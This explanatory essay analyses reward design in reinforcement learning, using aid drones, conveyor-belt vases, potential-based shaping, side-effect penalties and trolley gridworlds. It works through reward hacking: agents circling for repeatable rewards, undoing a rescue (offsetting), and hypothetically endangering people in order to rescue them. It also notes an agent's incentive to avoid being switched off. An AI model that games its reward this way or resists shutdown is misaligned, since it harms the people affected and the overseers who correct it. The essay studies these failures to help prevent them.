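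In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward for getting closer to the goal, but riding in the opposite direction carried no penalty. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, in effect collecting the reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the half that led away.

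Klassen (2016) illustrates the bicycle's problem with a small numerical example in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. Four positions in a row lead to the goal. Each move between positions has a reward of −1, and the move into the goal has a reward of 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 to the reward for each move between positions in the right direction, to help the agent learn. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so going forward and back gives a net reward of 1. Without a time limit or discounting, the agent can always get more total reward by going back and forth once more before reaching the goal.

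Slides from a course at Brown University (2024) give a football example in which a robot player earns reward for scoring goals and its designer adds a reward for getting the ball. The rewards for touching the ball can then add up to more than the reward for scoring. In the slides' bicycle example, unlike the 1998 one, the extra reward is for balancing. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the agent may ride in safe circles instead. According to the slides, designers can try to balance the sizes of the rewards against each other, but this is tricky in practice.

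In each of these cases, the designer added the repeatable reward to guide the agent toward another goal. But a rescue count is often the main reward, so there may be no larger reward, like the 100 points at the end of the bicycle's route, that the designer could raise until it exceeded what the agent earns from the loop.

### Aid drones

The machine ethics study closest to this problem includes a fix for it. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, asked whether designers should write moral rewards by hand or take them from mathematical models that specialists already use. They trained simulated drones on 20-by-20 grids with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the return of every action in every state. Each drone had to bring aid to a disaster area, cross a game reserve without scaring the animals, or carry a defibrillator to a patient in cardiac arrest. For each of these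 three tasks, they built five grids with random start and end cells, and on each grid they compared five hand-set rewards with one modelled reward, for a total of 90 experiments.

Each disaster grid contained five random *hotspots*, cells with a larger population and a higher GDP. The hand-set reward gave the drone points for entering a hotspot and for reaching the end cell, and subtracted 1 point for entering any other cell. Rigley and colleagues tried 10, 50 and 100 points for a hotspot and 0, 50 and 100 for the end cell, and found that 10 for a hotspot and 100 for the end cell worked best.

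This formula does not record whether a hotspot has already received aid, so a drone can leave and enter again for another payment. Suppose that an episode lasts until the drone reaches the end cell. With the study's discount factor of 0.96, moving in and out of a single hotspot forever is worth

(10 − 0.96) / (1 − 0.96²) ≈ 115

points, which is more than the 100 for finishing, even for a drone right beside the end cell. Under the first values they tried, 50 for a hotspot and 0 for the end, the same shuttle is worth about 626 and finishing is worth nothing. These are calculations from the published formula, and Rigley and colleagues do not report whether any drone behaved this way.

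For the modelled reward they took three equations by Song and Park (2019), which predict the deaths, the number of people affected and the cost of damage in a disaster from an area's GDP, size and population. A higher GDP lowers the first two predictions and raises the third. Multiplying the three predictions gives each cell a damage figure *d*, which serves as an estimate of its need for aid. Rigley and colleagues then subtracted the highest figure on the grid, so that the reward for entering a cell is

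*d* − *d*ₘₐₓ

and the end cell pays 50. The neediest cell now pays 0 and every other cell costs something. They say they shifted the figures below zero to stop the agent from circling around high-value cells.

Their worry was reasonable. At a discount factor of 0.96, a reward of *v* points per step, forever, is worth 25*v*. Without the shift, a drone that could circle among cells worth more than 2 points each would do better to circle than to finish for 50. After the shift, circling can't produce a net gain. The designers expected this exploit and blocked it, and Rigley and colleagues give no circling rate for unshifted rewards. The shift may leave one gap. If a grid let the drone hover in its neediest cell, hovering would incur no penalty, and the drone might prefer it to a heavily penalized flight to the end.

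### A constant on every step

Adding the same constant c to every cell keeps the cells in the same order, but the agent receives c at every step, so over an episode of N steps an undiscounted return of G becomes G + cN. A negative c therefore penalizes longer episodes, and a positive c rewards them.

Suppose an agent has three routes to an exit, and each rescue pays 10.

| Route | Steps | Rescues | Return, c = 0 | Return, c = −1 | Return, c = −2 | Return, c = +1 |
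|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 | −10 | 20 |
| Long | 18 | 2 | 20 | 2 | −16 | 38 |
| Wandering | 40 | 1 | 10 | −30 | −70 | 50 |

With no constant added to the reward at each step, the agent takes the long route and rescues both people. At −2 per step, it takes the short route and leaves one behind, because the second rescue adds 10 to the total reward but its eight extra steps subtract 16, and at +1 per step it wanders. The long route is no longer best once the penalty exceeds 1.25 per step, and a designer who picks a constant just to prevent circling may never calculate that threshold. A large enough penalty can also make it worthwhile for the agent to end the episode early by any available means.

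When every episode has the same length, adding a constant to the reward at each step doesn't change which behaviour scores highest. Taking 10 points from each step of the one-person world leaves the intended behaviour with −390 and the loop with −300, so the loop still scores higher. In their environments, Leike and colleagues use a default reward of −1 per step to encourage agents to finish sooner, but the boat race always lasts 100 steps, so a boat loses 100 points whatever it does. Shifting the reward stops a drone from circling only because the drone can end its flight.

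The shift also affects how to read the disaster results. Rigley and colleagues scored each route by its total damage relieved, the sum of *d* over the cells the drone visited, and by the average per cell. Ignoring discounting and the reward for arrival, the modelled reward for a route of N cells is that total minus N × *d*ₘₐₓ. Suppose *d*ₘₐₓ, the figure for the neediest cell, is 10, and a drone can choose between 20 cells with a total of 100 and 30 cells with a total of 120. The longer route has the higher total, but the drone takes the shorter one because its shifted reward is −100 rather than −180.

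The drone with the modelled reward relieved more total damage than the average of the five hand-set drones on four of the five grids, and more damage per cell on three. The best hand-set drone did better than the modelled one on some grids, and the hand-set results varied widely with the programmer's chosen numbers. A drone can raise its total by flying longer as well as by aiming better, so damage per cell is the safer guide to whether it sought out need. Both scores also use the damage formula behind the modelled reward, which favours the drone trained on it. "Relieved" overstates what the drones did, because the score credits a drone with all the predicted damage in a cell for flying there.

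### Animals and defibrillators

The game reserve has no loop to exploit, because both kinds of reward there only penalise the drone, except for a reward for reaching the end cell. Rigley and colleagues used published data on how land mammals react to drones. Their hand-set reward subtracted 10 or 50 points when the drone entered a cell where it would scare animals away. The modelled reward used the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard description of how predator and prey populations affect each other, to compare the ecosystem with and without the drone. It then penalised the drone in proportion to the difference.

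With the modelled reward, the drones caused no change in wildlife populations or the dynamics between species on any of the five grids. The drones with hand-set rewards caused significantly more change in both, although their rewards penalized scaring animals. This is better evidence for modelled rewards than the disaster result, because the drones with hand-set rewards did worse even on population change, which their own rewards penalized.

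Discounting may explain part of it. The first hand-set version subtracted 10 points for a disturbance and gave 100 at the end, with a discount factor of 0.9. Arriving in 10 steps is therefore worth 38.7 points, and arriving in 14 steps is worth 25.4. A drone that saves four steps by flying through one herd gains 13.3 points and loses at most 10. The values that worked best in the tests were a penalty of 50 and a final reward of 10, which would make that shortcut lose far more points than it gains.

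In the defibrillator task, the modelled reward depended on the patient's expected chance of survival,

0.549 × t^(−0.584)

where t is the time in minutes until the drone arrives, plus one minute for preparing the drone and setting up the device. This gives about 55% at one minute, 37% at two and 21% at five. Rigley and colleagues again shifted the reward below zero to stop the drone from circling near the patient. A drone that hovers beside a dying patient because the cells there have high survival rates is an alarming picture, but their other settings had already ruled it out as the best policy. The unshifted reward is never more than 0.549 per step, so at a discount factor of 0.9 hovering forever is worth at most 5.49, while delivery pays 50. Hovering would become the better choice only with a discount factor above about 0.989. So the fact that designers blocked an exploit does not show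 that it would have paid.

The modelled drone matched the best drones with hand-set rewards and beat their average. The most effective hand-set reward deducted 1 point for every cell. The only aim was to arrive quickly, so a more detailed formula helped little.

### Paying once, or charging for the way back

Designers can stop a loop in a more targeted way than shifting the whole reward, for example by rewarding the agent only once for rescuing each person. The state must then include a record of whom the agent has already rescued. Otherwise the same action in what looks like the same situation gives a reward of 10 on one occasion and 0 on another, and the agent can only learn an average. In *Delivery*, the gridworld by Peschl and colleagues, people disappear once the agent has helped them, so the map serves as the record.

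Such a record makes the learning problem larger. Six people whom the agent can rescue from a fire in any order give 2⁶ = 64 possible records, each combined with every arrangement of people and agent on the grid. Klassen shows a smaller case from the 1999 paper, in which an agent has to collect four numbered flags in order, so the record needs only five values, for zero to four flags collected. Outside a simulation, the robot also has to recognize a person it has carried before, perhaps through smoke.

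The other option is to charge the agent whenever the person returns to danger. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle lacked a charge of this kind for driving away from the goal. In the one-person world, the two repairs give these returns:

| Behaviour | Steps in danger | Every arrival pays | Only the first arrival pays | Each return to danger costs 10 | Each return to danger costs 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
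| One rescue, person stays safe | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten rescues, person safe at the end | 20 | 100 | 10 | 10 | −35 |
| One rescue, then back into danger for good | 38 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −5 |
| No rescue | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding only the first rescue of each person stops the agent from collecting points by repeatedly endangering and saving them, but it doesn't protect the person afterwards. Once the agent has its 10 points, its reward is the same whether it leaves the person in safety or carries them back into the fire. It also has no incentive to rescue them again if they wander back by themselves.

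A penalty of 10 points protects the person at the end of the episode, but without discounting it leaves the agent indifferent between one rescue and ten. With a smaller penalty, repeated rescues earn more than a single one. At 6 points, ten rescues earn 100 − 54 = 46, more than four times the intended return.

With a charge of 15, only the intended behaviour earns the maximum. But if the charge applies to every return to danger, including those the agent did not cause, it can discourage rescue. For a person with a 70% chance of walking back into the fire, the expected reward for a rescue is 10 − 0.7 × 15 = −0.5, and the agent does better to leave them there. Applying the charge only when the agent caused the return avoids this, provided the program can tell who caused what. (A penalty on side effects raises the reverse problem, because it can pay an agent to undo a rescue.)

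### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell looked for extra rewards that could guide an agent without ever creating a profitable loop. Their solution gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and pays the agent for changes in it. On a move from s to s′ the extra reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's bicycle example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A forward step now earns −1 + 3 = 2 points, and a backward step earns −1 − 3 = −4. An agent that steps forward and then back loses 2 points in total, the same as before the designer added anything to the reward.

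The same cancellation happens on every path. Over three steps, the extra rewards with their discounts are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses, or telescopes, to γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After T steps it is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is 0 once the episode is over, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), and the agent can't change where it started. It therefore gets the same total from the extra rewards whether it loops ten times or not at all. Setting the final potential to 0 matters when episodes can end in different states, because otherwise the extra rewards favour some endings over others.

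Klassen's version of the proof uses Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking it now and acting as well as possible afterwards. Adding potential-based rewards lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with these rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as one that starts with the potentials as its initial Q-values. The potential therefore acts like a first guess about which states are promising.

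However, a designer needs some idea of the solution to make a useful first guess. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the best return available from each state, which is what the agent is trying to learn. In a grid where moves succeed 80% of the time, a designer can approximate this potential by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 and negating the result. For a burning building, the designer would have to estimate how many people the agent can still reach, and how soon.

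The guarantee applies to any original reward, including a bad one. Suppose the one-person world keeps its 10 points per arrival and the designer adds a potential of 10 for "person safe" and 0 for "person in danger". The extra terms sum to 0 for every policy, so the loop still earns 100 and the intended behaviour still earns 10. Potential-based shaping would have fixed the bicycle example, where the original reward was sound, but it can't fix a count that rewards the same rescue ten times.

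### A difference as the whole reward

A designer can instead throw out the count and make the change in potential the entire reward. In the one-person world the agent would earn 10 when the person reaches safety and lose 10 when they return to danger, as it does with the reversal charge of 10. Without discounting, the return is

Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

so it depends only on how the episode begins and ends. The final potential must now keep its value. If the designer set it to 0, as the guarantee for added terms requires, every policy would earn the same and the agent would have no reason to rescue anyone.

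The *Goal* task in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of robot simulations, rewards the robot at each step in proportion to how much closer it has moved to its target and penalizes it at the same rate for moving away. A robot that drives in a circle back to its starting point gains nothing from this part of the reward. The task also gives a separate reward for each arrival at the target, and that part still counts events.

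For rescues, a difference has an advantage over rewarding only once, because the agent still earns 10 for helping someone who walks back into the fire. Unlike a penalty of 15, it never makes leaving that person there the better choice. But an undiscounted difference doesn't measure the time spent in danger. An agent that waits 38 steps and rescues the person in the last two earns 10, the same as one that acts at once, although the person's welfare ends at −40 instead of −2. Discounting helps, since with a factor of 0.9 the prompt rescue is worth 9 and the late one about 0.16.

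A state difference also depends on what the state includes. In the boat race, if the potential depended only on the boat's position, dithering would earn nothing, but neither would a full lap, because it ends on the tile where it started. To reward laps, the designer would have to add the boat's net clockwise progress to the state. In the one-person world, adding a count of completed rescues to the state would not help in the same way, because the count rises with every trip around the loop.

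## Undoing rescues and creating emergencies

In the one-person world, the agent carries the person back into the fire because the next rescue earns another 10 points. Even when a second rescue would earn nothing, an agent can have a reason to undo the first if its designer penalizes *side effects*, meaning changes to the surroundings that the task doesn't require. Designers use such penalties because they can't list everything an agent should leave alone. For example, a robot carrying a box across a room shouldn't break a vase on the way, but its reward function probably has no term for vases.

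### A vase on a conveyor belt

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tests several penalties in a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. An episode lasts 20 steps, and moving doesn't reduce the agent's reward. The agent should take the vase off and then stay put.

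With this reward alone, trained agents did almost exactly that. They scored 0.98 on the hidden performance function, on a scale where 1 stands for the desired behaviour and 0 for a broken vase. The trouble started with the penalty, which changes the reward at each step to

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state and s′ is the *baseline*, the state the program compares it with. The deviation measure d gives the distance between the two, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized.

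An obvious baseline is *inaction*, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start of the episode. On the conveyor belt, that state soon includes a broken vase. An agent that has saved the vase therefore loses points at every step for deviating from the baseline. It can stop the losses by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break. Undoing an effect after collecting the reward for it is called *offsetting*.

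Suppose the penalty is 1 point for each step on which the vase's situation differs from the baseline, and the agent takes the vase off on its second step. If the agent then stays put, the difference lasts for the other 18 steps and the return is 50 − 18 = 32. If it puts the vase back and the difference lasts only 6 steps, the return is 50 − 6 = 44. Leaving the vase alone from the start earns 0, so the agent does best by rescuing the vase and then destroying it.

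Weakening the penalty doesn't stop the agent from putting the vase back. At a hundredth of a point per step, the agent's return is 49.94 if it puts the vase back and 49.82 if it doesn't, because once it has its 50 points, its actions differ only in the penalty they incur. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and kept the one that performed best, but most of the penalties that used the inaction baseline still led to offsetting.

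The object in danger is a vase, so nobody's welfare is at stake, and the reward for removing it didn't cause the problem by itself. But the same penalty would work badly in the one-person world, even if the designer had already stopped the loop by rewarding only the first rescue. That reward alone leaves the agent indifferent to what happens after the rescue. In the baseline, the person never leaves the danger cell, so the agent would be penalised for each step on which they are safe. If the penalty is 0.1 per step, leaving them in safety for 38 steps earns 10 − 3.8 = 6.2. Carrying them straight back leaves them safe for only 2 steps and earns 9.8, so a penalty meant to prevent side effects gives the agent a reason to return the person to the fire.

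### Which penalties led to offsetting

Krakovna and colleagues combined the inaction baseline with eight deviation measures, most of which depend on *reachability*. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γᵣᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, and the maximum is over all policies. With the discount γᵣ at 0.99, a state six steps away has a reachability of about 0.94. Without discounting, any state that the agent can certainly reach counts as 1, however far away it is.

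*Unreachability* is 1 − R(s; s′), which measures how hard it is to get from the actual state to the baseline. *Relative reachability* averages, over all states in the environment, how much harder each is to reach from the actual state than from the baseline. *Attainable utility*, proposed by Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, makes the same comparison for the returns available under a range of other reward functions. The last two measures can count only losses, or both losses and gains.

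| Deviation measure | Changes that count | Result with the inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Losses | Offsetting |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Losses | No offsetting |
| Relative reachability, discounted | Losses | Offsetting |
| Relative reachability, discounted | Losses and gains | Offsetting |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted | Losses | No offsetting |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted | Losses and gains | Offsetting |
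| Attainable utility, discounted | Losses | Offsetting some of the time |
| Attainable utility, discounted | Losses and gains | Offsetting |

The two measures that avoided offsetting don't penalize the rescue. An agent that has saved the vase can still break it later, so no state has become unreachable and there is no penalty to offset. With discounting, the broken-vase states are a few steps further away than they would have been, and this small loss is enough to cause offsetting. If the measure also penalizes gains, the agent loses points for saving the vase because it can still reach states that the baseline no longer can. Krakovna and colleagues suspect that the result for attainable utility was mixed because learning had not converged.

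This evidence comes from agents trained with Q-learning over 10,000 episodes, with 20 random seeds for each penalty. However, the environment was built to bring out the behaviour.

Using the starting state as the baseline instead worked well for the vase with all eight measures. The vase is intact at the start, so letting it break moves the world away from the baseline, and the penalty favours the rescue. But this baseline caused a problem when the belt carried sushi to a hungry person. The agent only had to reach a goal square, which it could do just as fast without touching the food. With relative reachability or attainable utility, it took the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would have been an irreversible change. The starting-state baseline favours preventing a change whether or not anyone wants it.

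### Comparing with the last step only

Offsetting increases the agent's reward because, with the inaction baseline, the agent keeps losing reward for a rescue long after it happened. Turner and his colleagues proposed a *stepwise inaction* baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on its last step alone.

When the agent takes the vase off the belt, it incurs a penalty on the same step as it earns the 50 points, because doing nothing would have left the vase on the belt. On the next step, doing nothing would leave the vase safely off the belt, so the agent incurs no penalty for leaving it there but would incur a new one for putting it back.

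This simple version misses delayed effects. When the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing would also have let it break. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use *inaction rollouts*, which simulate doing nothing from both the actual state and the baseline state, then compare the two futures rather than only the present states. With this addition, none of the eight measures led to offsetting.

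To compute the baseline, they gave the program a perfect model of what doing nothing would lead to. A rescue robot in, say, a burning building would have to predict this. Doing nothing can also be harmful. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The penalty then wouldn't discourage the agent from spilling coffee in the car, because the baseline already includes the crash.

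With rollouts, the penalty for a rescue also depends on how much the rescue changes the future. Saving a life changes a great deal, and if the one-off penalty exceeds the reward, the agent will not attempt the rescue. The stepwise baseline removes the reason to undo a rescue, but the designer still has to set β low enough for the agent to attempt one.

### When undoing is right

Sometimes an agent should undo what it has done. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. From then on, the default outcome includes the broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. If the measure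 also counts gains, the agent would receive a second penalty for closing the door, because that changes what is going to happen.

The inaction baseline handles the door correctly. If the agent had never moved, the door would be shut and the vase intact, so closing the door brings the world back towards the baseline. The same property makes an agent put a rescued vase back on the belt. (Krakovna and colleagues work out the door example on a diagram with six states, so this part of the argument is derived on paper.)

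Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, suggest that undoing is desirable when it reverses something the agent did as a means to its task, such as opening the door, and undesirable when it reverses a consequence of completing the task, such as the vase being intact. A robot that opens a fire door to reach a trapped person should shut the door again before smoke spreads, but it should not put the person back. Penalties of this form don't capture this distinction, because d measures only how far the world is from the baseline.

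Krakovna and colleagues proposed allowing all offsetting and rewarding the agent for every state in which its task is complete. In the one-person world, that could mean 1 point for each step the person spends in safety, or 0.9 after the 0.1 penalty. The intended behaviour keeps the person safe for 38 steps and earns 38 × 0.9 = 34.2, while the loop with ten rescues keeps the person safe for only 20 steps and earns 18. This works because the number of safe steps directly measures welfare in such a small world.

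Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this repair. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent pursue states where the task is complete, despite their side effects. Many tasks, such as those of a robot that serves a whole city, have no clear moment of completion. The agent also keeps receiving reward after it finishes, which gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. They conclude that offsetting remains unsolved and that the field needs a new baseline.

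An agent that earns a point per step for each person it has rescued who is still safe can increase its total reward by endangering a bystander and then rescuing them. It has no reason to put anyone in danger if it instead earns a point per step for each person who is safe, whether or not the agent rescued them.

### Emergencies of the agent's own making

The rat catchers of Hanoi let their rats breed because more rats meant more tails. An agent rewarded for rescues has a similar reason to increase the number of people who need rescuing.

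Suppose the agent earns 10 points for each rescue and loses 50 for each death, and a rescue fails with probability p, in which case the person dies. Leaving a safe person alone earns 0. Endangering that person and then attempting a rescue earns, on average,

10(1 − p) − 50p = 10 − 60p

This is positive whenever p is below 1/6, or about 17%.

At a failure rate of 5%, each created emergency is worth 7 points on average. Without a time limit or discounting, the agent would never have a reason to stop, because the next emergency is always worth as much as the last. It would endanger the same person until a rescue failed, which on average happens after 19 successes. Its average return would be 190 points for the rescues minus 50 for the death, or 140, whereas leaving the person alone would earn nothing. Rewarding only one rescue per person doesn't remove the incentive if there are bystanders.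 By endangering twenty of them once each, the agent would also earn 140 points on average, with one expected death.

A larger penalty for deaths lowers the threshold but doesn't remove the incentive to create emergencies. With a penalty of 990 points per death, creating emergencies still raises the agent's expected reward when p is below 1%. The agent can also choose which emergencies to create, so p is the failure rate of the easiest rescue it can arrange, which may be far lower than the failure rate in real fires. A more skilful rescuer can therefore gain more from this exploit.

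Penalizing the agent for creating the danger works better. A penalty of 5 points halves the threshold to 1/12. A penalty of 10, which a reward for changes in potential already includes, removes the gain even if rescues never fail. If the program detects only half of the cases in which the agent caused the danger, the penalty has to be 20.

A test with a steady supply of real victims could easily miss the exploit, because the agent would usually attend to them first and create emergencies only in quiet periods. Rescuing a victim who would die without help earns 10 − 60p instead of −50, an advantage of 60(1 − p). At a failure rate of 5%, that advantage is 57 points, compared with 7 for a created emergency.

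For a trained agent to show this behaviour, several things have to be true of its environment:

- The agent can put a safe person in danger.
- The program registers that person as a new victim and pays the usual reward for rescuing them.
- Any penalty for endangering someone is smaller than the expected profit.
- The episode leaves enough time after the real rescues.
- Training includes enough exploration for the agent to try the harm and the rescue in sequence, since the harm earns nothing by itself.

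Several of the rescue experiments fail the first condition. Agents cannot increase the number of people in need in Wu and Lin's road task, Rigley and colleagues' disaster grids, or Peschl and colleagues' *Delivery*, so their failure to create emergencies there is no evidence that they wouldn't if they could. The conveyor belt lets an agent put a safe object in danger, and trained agents did so, but to avoid a penalty rather than to earn a second reward. The argument that agents would create emergencies to earn rewards is therefore based on the arithmetic, not on the recorded behaviour of any of these agents.

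### Rewarding other people's prospects

A designer could stop rewarding events and instead reward the agent for how well others can expect to do afterwards. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, tried this in gridworlds where a learning agent finishes its task and other agents, who follow fixed policies, then use the same space. On its last step, the learning agent receives its ordinary reward plus

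γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

V(s′) is the return another agent can expect starting from the final state s′. The learning agent may not know what is good for the others, so the sum runs over several possible functions V, each weighted by its probability P(V). The *caring coefficient* α₂ sets how much the others' expected returns count.

In the first set of experiments, agents prepare food in a shared kitchen and lose 1 point for every action. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared their reward with the ordinary one and with a version of the 2020 proposal by Krakovna and colleagues, which rewards the agent for its own ability to complete future tasks. The table gives the extra steps for the learning agent, then for the next agent.

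| Scenario | Ordinary reward | Own future tasks | Others' future return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad: an open fridge spoils the food | 0, cannot finish | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut: the next agent has an allergy | 0, cannot finish | 1, cannot finish | 2, 0 |
| Salt: the next agent is shorter | 0, cannot finish | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies: the next agent needs a hot oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the peanut scenario, an agent that considers only its own future cleans the kitchen in one step, which is enough for its own use. An agent that considers the next user takes two steps and disinfects it. In the conveyor belt scenario, Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for its own future tasks without a baseline, and it took the sushi from the hungry person in every episode. Adding an inaction baseline stopped this.

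An agent can sometimes help another a lot by giving up very little reward. An earlier version of *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues) describes two agents who work at the same time and need the same key to a factory. An agent with a low caring coefficient leaves with the key and scores −24, and the other agent scores −123 because it can't finish. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 point and raises the other's to −33, so the first agent returns it if its coefficient is above 1/90. With a coefficient above 1, the first agent lets the other go first, losing 8 points while the other gains 8, so the total stays the same.

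In the one-person world, if the reward measured the person's prospects at the end of the episode, the agent would gain nothing from the loop, because ten arrivals would earn no more than one. But it would have no reason to avoid the loop either, since the reward would depend only on the final state. The version for agents who act at the same time fixes this by giving the learning agent a share of the others' reward at every step. If the person's own reward is −1 for each step in danger, the agent loses points both for the loop and for creating emergencies.

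But the designer then has to supply the person's reward function, which counting rescues avoids. In the experiments, the agent usually knew the others' value function for certain. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that inaccurate value functions can lead to harmful behaviour. They also point out that different people's rewards may be on very different scales, so adding them up requires a judgement about how much each should count.

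Some harms can also go unpenalized because benefits offset them. One variant replaces V(s′) with the lower of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the initial state, so the agent loses points for leaving someone worse off but gains none for leaving them better off. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note in the earlier version that the best policy might still cause harm and do just enough good to make up for it. An agent could injure someone and then compensate them until their expected return was back to its original value. If V combines several people, the agent could injure one and compensate another.

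The agent may also have a reason never to finish, because it receives the reward for others' prospects only when it does. Suppose it has left someone with an expected return of −30 and can wait without penalty. It then loses 30 α₂ points if it finishes and none if it waits forever. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy will always finish if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and some policy is certain to finish. Under those conditions, waiting forever would accumulate an infinite penalty.

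### Requiring the vase to stay safe

A reward can also depend on the whole course of events. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, write rewards in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences. F(x) means that x is true at some point, and G(x) means that x is true throughout. From such formulas, their program builds a *reward monitor*, a small machine that reads each state as it occurs and outputs a reward. For the conveyor belt, the simpler specification gives a weight of 100 to each of two formulas:

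- F(vase off the belt) and G(vase not broken)
- G(vase not broken)

If the vase breaks, the monitor replaces all rewards for the rest of the episode with a fixed value, typically zero or a negative number. An agent that puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break would lose any reward it could still have earned. This specification treats each formula as true or false. A second, quantitative version measures from 0 to 1 how far a formula is satisfied, and also gives credit for getting close to the vase.

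Adalat and Belardinelli trained Q-learning agents on the conveyor belt for 2,000 episodes and repeated this 500 times. Agents with the environment's original hand-written reward averaged 61.0% on a hidden measure of task completion, compared with 27.1% for agents with the true-or-false monitor and 28.7% for agents with the quantitative monitor. Rewards also took longer to stabilize with the monitors, averaging 468 and 518 episodes, compared with 191 for the original reward.

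The averages cover every training episode, including the early ones in which the agent acted mostly at random, so they partly measure how fast the agents learned. They don't show that the agents found a new exploit. According to Adalat and Belardinelli, the task is hard to learn because the agent has only four or five steps to save the vase. After that, much of the reward is out of reach, but the episode continues. The specification describes the goal better than a reward for one event does, but agents learned less from it. This comparison was unlikely to expose flaws in the hand-written reward, since agents with a plain reward for removing the vase rarely misbehave on the conveyor belt.

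A specification also protects only what its formulas cover. The vase rule naturally becomes "the person is safe at some point and never dies". The loop in the one-person world satisfies this rule, just as the intended behaviour does, because the person survives all ten trips into danger. To rule out the loop, the designer has to add a requirement that a person who has reached safety stays there.

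A formula can also give an agent a reason to create an emergency. If the formula is F(someone rescued) and nobody in the building is in danger, the agent can satisfy it only by endangering someone and then rescuing them. Creating more victims after that gains the agent nothing, because the formula is either true or false and one rescue is enough to satisfy it. The problem can't arise on the conveyor belt, because the vase is in danger from the start. A better formula would be "whenever someone is in danger, they later reach safety", which an agent satisfies by doing nothing when nobody is in danger. The agent would satisfy it equally well by endangering someone and then rescuing them, so the designer would still need a separate formula that forbids the agent to put people in danger.

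## Whose harms count, and compared with what

A rule against putting people in danger works only if the program can identify which dangers the agent caused. The same problem arises with any reward that counts harms, because the program can subtract a point for everyone who gets hurt or only for the people the agent hurts. If the reward is for harms *avoided*, the program also needs a baseline, because it can't directly count harms that never happened.

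### All harms or only caused harms

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman scored the same acts under both rules. In the classic version of their trolley gridworld, X people stand on the main track, and a switch diverts the trolley to a side track with one bystander. The double version puts two people on the side track and lets the agent stop the trolley by pushing a large man in front of it. The doomsday version is the classic one with an added action that harms a great many people.

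The utilitarian score loses a point for each person harmed, whatever the cause. The deontological score, which represents theories that judge acts by rules, loses points only for harm the agent causes.

| Version | Event | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Trolley hits X people | −X | 0 |
| Classic | Agent switches, trolley hits 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Double | Trolley hits X people | −X | 0 |
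| Double | Agent switches, trolley hits 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Double | Agent pushes the large man | −1 | −4 |
| Doomsday | Trolley hits X people | −X | 0 |
| Doomsday | Agent switches, trolley hits 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Doomsday | Agent triggers doomsday | −300 | −10 |

With five people on the main track, the utilitarian score favours switching in the classic version and pushing in the double version. The deontological score favours doing nothing in both.

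In the deontological column, Ecoffet and Lehman ranked switching in the double version above pushing, although a plain count of the people the agent hurts would give −2 for switching and −1 for pushing. They chose this order to match the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using someone's injury as a means is worse than causing it as a foreseen side effect. A designer who wants a deontological agent therefore has to score how each harm comes about as well as who caused it.

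### Putting the two scores to a vote

A designer who can't decide between the theories can give each one a *credence*, a degree of belief, with the credences adding up to 1. The simplest way to combine the theories is to multiply each one's score by its credence and add the results. But the two scores have no common unit. At equal credences, the agent in the classic version should switch when X is above 2. If the designer multiplies every deontological score by 10, which doesn't change that theory's ranking of the options, the agent should switch only when X is above 11. Ecoffet and Lehman's trained agents changed their choices when the deontological scores were ten times larger.

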